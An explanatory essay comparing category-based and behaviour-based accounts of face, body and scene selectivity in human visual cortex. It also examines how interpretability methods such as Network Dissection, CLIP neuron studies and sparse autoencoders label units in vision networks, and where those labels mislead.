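# Category-selective units in vision networks: do they track categories or properties that matter for a goal?

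## How brain regions and network units come to be called category-selective

A brain region or network unit is called category-selective if it responds more strongly to one kind of stimulus, such as faces, than to the others tested. Neuroscientists use the term for regions of the occipitotemporal cortex, the part of the visual cortex that runs from the back of the brain along its side and underside. Some of these regions respond most to faces, others to bodies, scenes, tools or written words, and their locations are much the same from person to person. Artificial neural networks that process images contain units with similar response patterns. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, often give these units short names such as "face detector".

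Researchers disagree about what the selectivity tracks. The traditional view is that a region that responds most to faces is specialised for faces as a category. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* that such a region instead represents whatever visible properties matter for a kind of behaviour, such as dealing with other people, and that the weight of each property shifts with the viewer's goal. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) presents a third view, that face cells merely respond to visual features that are more common in pictures of faces than in pictures of objects. Any of these three explanations could also apply to a unit in a network.

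### What fMRI measures

Most of the evidence about the human regions comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygen content of the blood around the neurons. When a patch of cortex becomes more active, the supply of oxygenated blood rises by more than the tissue uses, and the signal increases (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022, *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*). The scanner gives one value every second or two for each voxel, a small cube of tissue often about 2 mm across.

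A voxel pools a very large number of neurons, and the signal also spreads sideways. Himmelberg and colleagues estimated the spread at about 3.5 mm in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. A "face-selective" voxel can therefore contain neurons with mixed preferences.

The fMRI signal is a fairly good stand-in for neural activity in early visual cortex. When experimenters raise an image's contrast, the signal in humans grows in proportion to the firing rates that electrodes record in monkeys. The link is looser elsewhere. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen use while 40 people did mental arithmetic or recalled events from their lives. They calculated it from blood flow, arterial oxygen content and the share of that oxygen the tissue extracted. In about 40% of the voxels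 whose signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions mostly outside the visual cortex. On average, oxygen use rose across the areas where the signal rose, but there was no matching drop where the signal fell. A strong positive response to faces in visual cortex is therefore among the safer fMRI results to interpret as neural activity, while a decrease is harder to interpret.

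### Where the regions lie and how a localizer finds them

Three regions come up often. The fusiform face area (FFA) lies on the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain. The parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds most to scenes, lies on the neighbouring fold, closer to the midline. The extrastriate body area (EBA) lies on the outer side of the occipitotemporal cortex. Each region is found in both hemispheres. *An empirical investigation of the benefit of increasing the temporal resolution* gives their average positions in 16 or 17 people. In the right hemisphere, the peak of the PPA was 29 mm from the midline, the FFA 43 mm and the EBA 51 mm. The EBA was also about 16 mm further back than the FFA and 20 mm higher.

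Averages like these only roughly predict where the regions lie in any one brain, so researchers usually locate them in each volunteer with a localizer, a standard set of images used to find selective tissue by comparing responses to different categories. Zhang and Gallant (2026), in *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, describe a typical one. It had six runs of four and a half minutes, divided into 16-second blocks. Each block showed 20 pictures of a single kind (places, faces, body parts, animals, household objects or scrambled objects), each for 300 milliseconds followed by a half-second blank. Voxels that responded more to faces than to objects defined the FFA, those that responded more to body parts than to objects defined the EBA, and those that responded more to places than to objects defined the PPA.

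The criteria for selectivity vary between laboratories. To find face-selective regions, some subtract the response to houses instead of objects from the response to faces. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) counted a voxel as face-selective only if it responded more to faces than to objects and also more to faces than to scenes, each at p < 0.0001. Localizers also use only a few kinds of stimulus, which cannot reveal how a region responds to everything else, as Ritchie and colleagues argue forcefully. Volunteers usually do one undemanding task throughout. In Janini and Cichy's study, it was a one-back task, in which they watched for a picture that repeated the one before it. Because the viewer's goal stays constant, a localizer of this sort cannot show whether the response depends on that goal.

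### Units, and the same images run through a network

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. In each layer, small grids of learned weights, called filters, slide across the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a map with a number at every position, which is high where the local pattern matches the filter. A unit is one position in one map. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) count 43,264 units (256 maps of 13 by 13 positions) in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an influential early network. They treat the same filter at two positions as two units because its selectivity differed between positions.

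In vision transformers, it is less clear what counts as a unit. A transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a long list of numbers, and mixes information between the patches in layer after layer. *IRIS* (2026), a framework for measuring how such networks respond to the orientation of a pattern, acknowledges this difficulty and works with several candidates. A unit can be one position in the list, or a neuron in the small sub-network that processes each patch within a layer. *IRIS* relies mainly on a third candidate, a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network that re-expresses the list as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. In every case it averages over the patches, which leaves one number per unit per image, enough for a localizer.

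Janini and Cichy ran their localizer on eight networks as well as 32 people. For each network unit, they compared responses to faces, objects and scenes, using 150 images of each. They kept units that responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes (p < 0.001 for each comparison) as face-selective candidates, and chose scene-selective candidates the same way. They then tested the candidates on two other image sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In the final stage of every network, the selectivity held up, and about 3.6% of units there counted as face-selective and 3.2% as scene-selective. In earlier layers, units chosen using one image set lost their preference on the others, so the first test alone would have mislabelled many units as face-selective.

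### Putting a number on selectivity

A significance test tells you that a difference exists. To say how large it is, many studies use d′ ("d prime"), which divides the difference between two average responses by the typical spread of the responses:

d′ = (mean A − mean B) / √((variance A + variance B) / 2)

Suppose a unit's responses, measured relative to its response to a blank image, are 4, 6, 8 and 10 for four faces and 3, 3, 3 and 7 for four objects. The means are 7 and 4, and the variances (the average squared distances from the mean) are 5 and 3. The denominator is √((5 + 3) / 2) = 2, so d′ = (7 − 4) / 2 = 1.5. Although the means are one and a half standard deviations apart, one object produces a larger response (7) than two of the four faces (4 and 6).

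Published values are often much lower. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, a study of single face cells, includes any cell whose peak d′ is at least 0.2. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) ran a human localizer on Topo-Omni, a network that takes video, sound and text. They report a d′ of 0.36 for its face units and 0.21 for both its scene units and its body units. If responses to faces and non-faces followed bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.36 would mean that a randomly chosen face evokes a larger response than a randomly chosen non-face only about 60% of the time. A group of units can be face-selective by a statistical test and still respond to many other things.

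A count of "face units" also means little unless one knows the index and the cut-off. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* divides the difference between the two means by their sum and calls a unit face-selective above one third, when it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects. The unit in the example scores 3/11, or 0.27, and fails, although its d′ is far above the cut-off of 0.2 used elsewhere. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* uses a version of d′ that drops the minus sign, so a unit that responds unusually weakly to faces can score as high as one that responds strongly.

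### Three things called a goal

The behavioural view makes selectivity depend on goals, and with networks that word covers three different things.

The training objective is the quantity that training optimises. Janini and Cichy's networks were trained, roughly, to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph (cropped, flipped or recoloured) and distinguishable outputs for different photographs. Training used no labels for what the photographs showed. The objective plays no part after training ends.

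A task signal is an input that specifies what a trained network should do with the current image. It is usually a text instruction, such as a request to name the action in a scene. The signal can change from one moment to the next while the network's weights stay fixed.

Another factor is the aim of an animal or agent that acts. Ritchie and colleagues imagine a jogger who comes across a woman walking her dog. The jogger might run past or stop to pet the dog. Whether the dog looks friendly matters somewhat for running past it and much more for petting it, though the scene is the same. This is what they mean by goal-dependence. A task signal can partly stand in for such an aim because it too can change while the image stays the same, but a network that answers a question about a photograph is not trying to act in the scene.

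If networks trained on different objectives develop different units, that is evidence about how selectivity arises. It does not show whether an existing unit would respond differently under another goal. These two questions are easy to confuse when the result is reported as evidence that selectivity depends on goals.

A line of notation makes the difference plain. A trained network that takes only images computes, for each unit,

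r = f(image)

where r is the response. The training objective shaped f, but it is not one of the inputs. Give the network the same photograph twice and r comes out the same, whatever the experimenter has in mind for the output. No such network can show goal-dependence in its response to a fixed image, and its failure to do so is no evidence against the behavioural view, because the design rules the effect out in advance. The only way to change the response is to change the weights, and that produces a different f.

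A network with a task signal computes

r = f(image, task)

and here the response to one photograph can differ between instructions. It need not, since a function can ignore one of its inputs. It also depends on where in the network one looks. In Topo-Omni a vision encoder processes the images first, and text enters only afterwards, in a language module that combines the two. A unit in the encoder still computes f(image), however many instructions the whole system accepts. Even in the language module the order of the inputs counts. In a standard decoder each position draws only on the positions before it, so an instruction placed after the image cannot alter the responses at the image's own positions.

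### Gain changes and tuning changes

A change of task can alter a unit's responses in more than one way. For example, a unit might give 8 for a face, 4 for a dog and 2 for a house. If a new task changes these responses to 12, 6 and 3, each has grown by half, which is a gain change. If they become 5, 9 and 2, the unit now responds most to the dog, which is a tuning change. Responses of 8, 7 and 2 are an intermediate case, because they keep the order but not the proportions. Zhang and Gallant define tuning as the whole profile of a voxel's responses across object categories, so they would count this as a tuning change, but it would not qualify under a stricter definition that requires a change in what the unit prefers. Both effects occur in the brain. In the monkey recordings that Zhang and Gallant review, attention changes the gain of neurons as early as the primary visual cortex and shifts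 the tuning of neurons in V4, a later visual area, towards the attended feature.

A pure gain change, which multiplies all of a unit's responses by the same factor, affects the measurements described above differently. It leaves d′ unchanged, because the difference between the means and the spread grow together, so a comparison of d′ across tasks would not detect it. A localizer's plain subtraction, faces minus objects, would grow by the full factor. More voxels might then pass the threshold, so a region could seem to expand although no preference had changed.

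Pooling can also change a voxel's preference when no neuron's preference has changed. For example, suppose a voxel has just two neurons, one responding 8, 2 and 2 to the face, the dog and the house, and the other 2, 6 and 2. Their totals are 10, 8 and 4, so the voxel looks face-selective. If a task doubles the gain of the second neuron alone, the totals become 12, 14 and 6, and the voxel now prefers the dog. Network units don't have this problem if they are read one at a time, which is an advantage of networks for this question.

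Gain changes fit easily with the category view, since a face region that responds more strongly when faces matter is still a face region. A unit or neuron that came to prefer something other than faces whenever the task called for it would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

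## The view that face, body and scene regions are specialised for categories

On the category view, the FFA, PPA and EBA are largely reserved for perceiving faces, places and bodies. Kanwisher (2010), whose laboratory had identified all three regions, argued for this view in *Functional specificity in the human brain*. She claims that each region responds more during one function than during any other. Many imaging studies show only that a function activates one region more than it activates the rest of the brain. A region could meet that weaker standard for faces and still respond just as strongly to cars.

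Researchers find these regions in virtually everyone without brain damage, and the effect is large. According to Kanwisher, each region responds about twice as strongly to its preferred category as to anything else, which might mean a 2% rise in the fMRI signal instead of a 1% rise. Researchers can find the region in each volunteer with a short localizer scan, then measure its response under any number of new conditions. They need fresh data for these measurements, because if they use the same scans to select the voxels and measure the effect, voxels that favoured faces by chance will inflate the result.

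### The founding experiments

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, showed 15 people pictures of faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus responded significantly more to the faces. This difference could have many causes, so they ran further comparisons on the same area in each person, with five people per comparison. The area responded more to intact two-tone faces than to scrambled ones, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands. It also responded more to faces than to hands when the volunteers had to match consecutive pictures.

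Each comparison tests a rival explanation. Houses, like faces, are similar members of one category, so the difference in response between them counts against the idea that the region handles fine distinctions of every kind. Hands are also human, so the difference between faces and hands counts against the idea that the region responds to anything human. The matching task made volunteers attend to both hands and faces, which makes it harder to argue that faces simply attract more attention.

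Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account of its Specialization*, defends another form of the idea about fine distinctions. In this view, the FFA's apparent preference for faces comes from perceptual expertise, which nearly everyone has with faces. Kanwisher thinks later evidence rules this out. She reports that in scans of high enough resolution, no object other than a face had produced more than half the FFA's response to faces. The strength of that response also varied from trial to trial with people's success at detecting a face and identifying whose it was.

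Epstein and Kanwisher (1998), in *A cortical representation of the local visual environment*, found that the parahippocampal place area (PPA) responded to scenes even when people viewed them passively. It responded only weakly to single objects and not at all to faces. Empty rooms evoked as strong a response as the same rooms with furniture, and more than twice the response to the furniture alone on a blank background. The response fell when they rearranged the surfaces of a scene so that the surfaces no longer formed a coherent space. Epstein and Kanwisher concluded that the PPA represents places by encoding the geometry of the surroundings.

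That conclusion brings this account of the PPA close to the behavioural view. "Place" here means scenes that share a visible property, spatial layout, which people need in order to find their way through a room. A region that responds to layout would give the same results in this experiment whether its role was to represent a category or to support navigation.

*A Cortical Area Selective for Visual Processing of the Human Body* (Downing, Jiang and colleagues, 2001) reported finding the body region, called the extrastriate body area (EBA), in every volunteer. According to MIT News, the EBA responded strongly to images that look very different from one another, including hands, feet, ears and elbows, and photographs, silhouettes and stick figures of whole people. It responded much less to objects of similar shape and to stick figures whose lines had been rearranged so that they no longer formed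 a person. Mammals evoked a moderate response, and human faces evoked no more response than inanimate objects did. A preference for particular lines or outlines would not easily explain the weaker response to rearranged stick figures, although a preference for some more complex feature might.

Each of these studies concentrated on a single region. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, searched more widely, scanning 12 people while they viewed scenes and 19 categories of object. According to Kanwisher, the team chose some categories because they might have mattered in evolution (snakes, spiders, predators, prey, food), some because they are common in modern life (cars, chairs), and others because they had come up in studies of patients with brain damage (fruits and vegetables, musical instruments). The FFA, PPA and EBA each responded significantly more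 to the expected category than to the next most effective of the other 19. The team found no new region strongly selective for any other category. A region in the middle temporal gyrus that earlier work had linked to tools responded no more strongly to tools than to fruits and vegetables.

This result is better evidence that the known regions are selective than that no others exist. Comparing a region's response to its preferred category with its responses to 19 others is a much harder test than comparing it with one, but failing to find further regions in 12 people may only show that the scans were too coarse. Kanwisher's own laboratory looked for a word-selective region for several years and missed it. The region was about a tenth of the FFA's volume, and appeared in most people once the resolution improved.

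Kanwisher also worried that researchers find selectivity for faces and places because they look for it. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, had listed a sense of people and a sense of place without real evidence. Her group therefore wrote an algorithm that searches for common response profiles among voxels, with no information about where the voxels lie. Given responses to eight categories, its five most robust profiles included ones for faces, places and bodies. The group then split each category into two conditions without giving the algorithm the pairings, and it still found a profile that was high for both sets of faces. The analysis therefore did not depend on the experimenters' labels, but the experimenters still chose the pictures, and faces, places and bodies made up a sizeable share of them. Kanwisher called for a test with images closer to everyday visual experience.

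### Why a recognition system might have such regions

Holders of the category view usually place these regions in the ventral stream, the pathway from the primary visual cortex into the temporal lobe. On the standard account, this pathway's function is to recognise objects. James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust gave an influential version of this account in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (2012). Recognition is difficult because one object casts endless different images on the retina. Pixel by pixel, a left profile of one person can resemble another person's left profile more than it resembles the first person's face from the front. The images of the two people are tangled together, and no simple rule applied to the pixels will separate them.

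The ventral stream untangles them in stages. Early neurons respond to edges in small parts of the visual field. Later ones respond to more complex shapes and tolerate changes in position, size and, to some extent, viewpoint. By the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the stream in monkeys, a weighted sum is often enough to tell one object from another:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ > c

Here r₁ to rₙ are the responses of n neurons, the w's are fixed weights and c is a threshold. Across many views, if the sum exceeds c, the object is a face, or a particular person's face.

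This account does not require a face region. Neurons useful for faces could be scattered among neurons useful for chairs, and the weighted sum would work just as well. *Category selectivity in human visual cortex* (Peelen and Downing, 2017) reviews two proposals for why neurons useful for the same category cluster. One is that different categories need different computations. When a head turns, every face changes in much the same way, so what the brain learns from one face helps with other faces but little with chairs. (Networks trained to recognise both faces and objects also tend to develop partly separate units for each.) The other proposal, from Kalanit Grill-Spector and Kevin Weiner, is that clustering lets later brain regions read out category information quickly, at whatever level of detail they need.

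Either proposal explains why separate machinery might be useful, but neither explains why faces, places and bodies get it when most other categories do not. Kanwisher points to their importance for survival and to how much time people spend looking at them, and she leaves open how much each factor contributes.

### Evidence from stimulation and brain damage

A strong response to faces in a brain region doesn't show that a person needs that region to see faces. To test that, researchers have to disrupt the region and see whether perception changes.

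In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues electrically stimulated the brain of a patient who had electrodes on the surface of his right temporal lobe before epilepsy surgery. Two of the electrodes lay over face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus. When current passed between them, he said that the faces of people in the room had metamorphosed, while objects looked normal. Faces did not change during sham stimulation or when current passed through a nearby pair of electrodes without face selectivity. He could still name pictures of famous people, so the stimulation altered how faces looked without abolishing recognition.

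In 2017, Gerwin Schalk, Kanwisher and colleagues reported a different effect in another patient. Stimulating face-selective sites made him see parts of faces on whatever he was looking at, even a box or a ball. This counts against the idea that the region handles objects in general, because we would then expect the box itself to change shape. But each result comes from a single patient's own description of what they saw.

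In a 2006 study, Arash Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether a very noisy picture showed a face. Stimulating face-selective sites in the inferior temporal cortex with weak currents made the monkeys more likely to answer "face", especially where the neurons were more face-selective. Stimulating other sites had no such effect. In 2017, Sebastian Moeller and colleagues found that stimulating face regions strongly disrupted monkeys' judgements of whether two faces were the same. It also altered their judgements of some objects, particularly roughly face-shaped ones.

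In healthy people, transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can briefly disrupt a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull. In 2009, David Pitcher and colleagues used it on three neighbouring regions of the right hemisphere while volunteers told apart similar faces, bodies or objects. Pulses over the occipital face area, which lies behind the FFA, impaired only judgements of faces. Pulses over the EBA impaired only judgements of bodies, and pulses over an object-selective region impaired only judgements of objects. General distraction from the pulses can't explain this, because stimulating each region left the other two tasks unimpaired. The FFA lies too deep for TMS, so the evidence for it has to come from electrodes and brain damage.

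Damage to the visual cortex can leave people unable to recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. Peelen (2024), in *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience*, traces the name to a 1947 report by Joachim Bodamer and treats such patients as early evidence for specialised face mechanisms. According to Kanwisher, patients with damage in or near the parahippocampal place area (PPA) have trouble taking in spatial layout and knowing where they are. Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann reported the reverse of prosopagnosia in 1997. After a head injury, a man known as CK could hardly read or recognise objects but recognised upright faces normally. His case answers the common objection that face recognition suffers first only because faces are harder to tell apart than objects, since in that case nobody would lose object recognition and keep face recognition.

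### How often does face recognition fail on its own?

Behrmann later questioned this kind of evidence. In 2018 she and Joel Geskin reviewed four decades of published cases of congenital prosopagnosia, in which people have lifelong trouble recognising faces and no known brain injury. Only 238 cases included enough data to judge object recognition as well. Of these, 80.3% had difficulty with both faces and objects, and 19.7% (about 47 people) had difficulty with faces alone. If the brain had separate machinery for faces, one might expect more of them to have difficulty with faces alone.

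Lúcia Garrido, Brad Duchaine and Joseph DeGutis replied that the criteria for an object deficit were too lenient. If a score at least two standard deviations below average counts as a deficit, about 2.3% of healthy people would fail any one test, but 21% (1 − 0.977¹⁰) would fail at least one of ten independent tests. Katie Gray and Richard Cook replied that difficulties with faces and with objects may be separate developmental conditions that often occur together, as other developmental conditions do.

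Kanwisher also argued in 2010 that a stroke rarely destroys all of one functional region and nothing else, so clean deficits would be rare even if the regions were completely specialised. The same reasoning applies to a developmental disorder that affects a wide stretch of cortex. The 80% figure is therefore not strong evidence against specialisation. But a typical person with prosopagnosia is also poor evidence for specialisation, and the argument for it depends on a minority of well-tested cases and the stimulation results.

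### What specialisation does not rule out

A face region may represent much more about a face than its presence. Kanwisher describes the FFA as sensitive to eyes, noses and mouths, to their arrangement, and to hair, and as only partly tolerant of changes in viewpoint. A widely used model of face perception gives the fusiform gyrus the main role in identity, and the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the temporal lobe, the main role in gaze, expression and lip movement. Finding information about expression or head pose in a face region is therefore not evidence against the category view, because its holders expect such a region to encode how faces differ.

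The view also does not require each category to have one compact region with sharp borders. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, mapped face-selective regions in 1,053 people and found two separate ones on the fusiform gyrus in 68.76% of hemispheres. Kanwisher had allowed for this possibility and compared such a system to an archipelago. She conceded that specialisation would be less convincing if the regions were thoroughly mixed with other kinds of tissue, or if their borders were arbitrary cut-offs on a smooth gradient. Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie, in *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex*, think the landscape of selectivity looks more like a range of connected hills than a lone peak, but they still hold that category-selectivity remains after experimenters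 control for visual features.

The regions need not be innate either. Kanwisher leaned towards an inborn face system in 2010, partly because monkeys reared for up to two years without seeing a face could still tell faces apart. A later experiment that Op de Beeck and colleagues review suggests otherwise. Two monkeys raised without faces had no face regions at eight or nine months, although their selectivity for hands was normal. Reading is an even clearer case, since writing is only a few thousand years old. Kanwisher cites a study of illiterate Chinese adults whose word region responded selectively to characters only after several months of reading lessons, which shows that a region can be specialised for a category learned in adulthood.

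More importantly for goal-dependence, Kanwisher accepts that attention can strongly change how these regions respond, and that closing one's eyes and imagining a face is enough to activate the FFA.

Even with these allowances, the view can be tested. It would be hard to defend if some non-face object regularly activated the FFA as strongly as faces do, or if disrupting the FFA impaired the perception of objects as much as the perception of faces. Its weak point is the FFA's response to non-faces, which can be as much as half its response to faces. Kanwisher lists as an open question whether the FFA plays a smaller part in perceiving other things.

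### The view since 2017

Downing, who led the body and 20-category studies, has since moved away from recognition as the explanation. Peelen and Downing argue that face, body, scene and tool regions belong to larger brain networks for social life, navigation and tool use, and represent their category in whatever format those tasks need. They cite evidence that the PPA responds when people blind from birth explore miniature scenes by touch, which visual recognition can hardly explain. This argument doesn't extend to every region, because a study of blind people found no selectivity for animals in the posterior fusiform gyrus. Peelen and Downing still link each region to a category but explain the link by behaviour, so their position is between Kanwisher's and that of Ritchie and colleagues.

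Some researchers still hold the recognition account. Hiersche and Saygin (2025) call object recognition the "primary role" of this cortex in their title, *Leveraging ventral temporal cortex's primary role in object recognition*. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, count selectivity for faces, scenes, bodies and words among the most reproducible findings in the science of vision. According to a 2025 talk abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Face and Body Perception* session, the FFA, PPA and EBA have a specific kind of selectivity, distinct from that of network units. The researchers predicted responses in these human regions from weighted combinations of a network's units. The predictions were good, and removing the category-selective units made no significant difference to them. Other units may carry the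 same information, but the result means that a network's "face units" need not be the part that best matches the brain's face region.

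## How network units are labelled as face or scene detectors, and what the labels leave open

A localizer starts with a category and finds the units that respond more to it than to other categories. Interpretability researchers usually start with a unit instead, collect the images that activate it most, and label the unit a detector of whatever those images have in common.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied this method to a network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The network received no labels for the objects in the scenes. For each unit, the team found the photographs that activated it most, then covered small patches of each photograph, one position at a time, to see which part the unit depended on. Online workers saw the top 60 images, cut down to those parts.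 They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and said whether the name referred to something simple, like a colour, or something complex, like an object or a whole scene.

A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit its name. If 48 of them show lamps, the precision of "lamp" is 80%. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 75%, and about 60% of the units in each layer met it. Many units in the later layers were named after objects, more than in a network of the same design trained to recognise objects, probably because objects help to tell scenes apart. When the team removed as much as they could from bedroom photographs without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases. A "bed detector" in this network therefore detects something useful for the network's task, so the label fits both the category view and the behavioural view.

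Researchers can also synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit by repeatedly making small changes calculated to raise the unit's activation. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) made 100 such images for each unit, using a generator that kept them fairly realistic. Volunteers said whether a unit's images had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, which. For AlexNet's output units, each of which stands for a named category, at least 80% of viewers saw the same kind of object across the images in 59% of cases. For units in the two hidden layers tested, the figures were 4% and 3%. Everyone saw dogs in one hidden unit's images. The photograph that activated that unit most showed a retriever, but the category with the highest average response was "monitor".

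### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers' free choice of name with a fixed list of concepts and a score. Its image collection, Broden, combines several sets of pictures whose contents people had already outlined and named. It covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method treats each filter's whole map as one unit.

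The method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position of its map.
2. Find the activation level, T, that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep only the regions where the activation reaches T. These regions form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the regions that people labelled with each concept.

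The comparison uses a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both the mask and the labelled regions / pixels in either

Both counts cover the whole collection, except images that have no labels of the relevant type. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit is classed as a detector for that concept. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the one with the highest IoU becomes the label.

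For example, suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels, people labelled 50,000 pixels as "head", and 4,000 pixels are in both. Together, the two regions cover 10,000 + 50,000 − 4,000 = 56,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/56,000, or about 0.07. The unit counts as a head detector, although 60% of its mask lies outside heads and the mask misses 92% of the head pixels.

The cut-off has to be low because the activation threshold is strict. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept fills 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when the whole mask falls on the concept. Some units score much higher than the cut-off. Bau and colleagues' project website lists units in a deeper network with scores of 0.14 for "house", 0.22 for "dog" and 0.29 for "train".

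To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether the label described most of them. They included only units for which people had already agreed on a label. In the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some disagreements between people and the algorithm are relevant to what the units track. People labelled one unit "windows", while the algorithm chose "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk". In both cases, one label names a kind of thing and the other a visual feature, and the top images fit either.

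Bau and colleagues tested whether units match concepts simply because there are over a thousand to choose from. They replaced the 256 units of a layer with random mixtures of them. Together, the mixtures carried exactly the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The labels therefore reflect something about individual units that arbitrary mixtures mostly lack, but a unit labelled "windows" could still be responding to a chequered pattern.

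### From CLIP to automatic captions and sparse autoencoders

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units with more abstract preferences in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One unit responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". The paper also reports that a person detector in an older network, Inception v1, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. A shared visual feature could easily explain the older unit's preference for photographs, but it can hardly explain why the CLIP unit responds to both a costume and a printed word.

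OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, also reports that the team could not find a "San Francisco" unit in CLIP, although CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco. The information may be spread across many units, in which case labelling them one at a time would miss it.

Naming thousands of units by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the work. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main methods. Compositional Explanations extends Network Dissection to combinations of concepts, such as "cat OR dog". MILAN trains a small network to describe in words the images that most activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match units with concepts without hand-outlined objects. MAIA gives a language model tools to edit or generate images while it works out a description. Linear Explanations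 describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

In 2026, researchers often use a vision-language model to label units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 images by how strongly they activate a unit and gives the top 20 to such a model, which classifies the unit as responding to one feature or several unrelated ones and writes a short description. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label units over repeated rounds, without any extra training. A model that sees only the top images has the same evidence as Zhou and colleagues' workers, so automation alone doesn't make the labels more reliable.

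Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also label the features of sparse autoencoders, hoping that each feature stands for only one thing. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared such features with the fMRI responses of eight people to the same photographs. They took the features in CLIP's last layer that best matched voxels in the FFA, the EBA and regions selective for scenes, words and food. Each feature's top five images showed what the region's name would suggest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between a voxel and its best-matching feature in any of the networks reached 0.76 but averaged only about 0.24.

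Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, built a similar dictionary of 1,000 features from DINOv3, a network trained without category labels. They give the features names such as "faces", "zebra" and "tennis". The features with the largest weights in predicting face, body and scene regions were also the expected ones. To choose the pictures that illustrate a feature, the team can add a step that groups the top images by similarity and keeps 20 with a shared concept. The pictures then look more consistent, but the step can throw out the very images that would show that a name is wrong or too narrow. (They compare the results with and without it in an appendix.)

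### What a label can get wrong

A unit's top images show only its strongest responses. Gale and colleagues' clearest example is an AlexNet unit whose 60 most activating photographs included 59 monarch butterflies. With a precision of 98%, it easily meets Zhou and colleagues' standard for a monarch detector. But the 721,536 photographs tested included 1,241 monarchs. The other 1,182 monarchs activated the unit less than the top 60 photographs did, and 72 of them did not activate it at all.

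Lowering the threshold captures more monarchs, but also far more photographs of other things. At the level that best balanced the two kinds of error, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold showed something other than a monarch. This is weaker evidence against the label than it seems, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. Even if a unit responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other photographs, about 85% of the photographs it responded to would show something else. The share of monarchs the unit misses is better evidence against the label, because it does not depend on how rare monarchs are.

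Averages can also mislead. The unit scores 0.92 on the selectivity index (the difference between two mean responses divided by their sum), so its average response to monarchs is 24 times its average response to everything else. The ratio can be this large because about 83% of all the photographs did not activate the unit.

Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarch butterflies than in other categories, which is essentially the feature view of face cells. They accept that "detector" could have a looser meaning, such as responding to most members of a category while producing more hits than false alarms, but they found no hidden unit in AlexNet that qualified as one. Stricter detectors do exist in some small networks trained to remember several words at once, where some units respond more to every word with a particular letter than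 to any word without it.

Gale and colleagues also found this problem in three networks other than AlexNet, when they examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus". On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but no unit reached 75% precision, and one had no buses among the 60 photographs that activated it most. The comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, which uses a different set of images and measures whether a unit picks out the right part of an image. It still shows that a label assigned using one image set may not hold on another.

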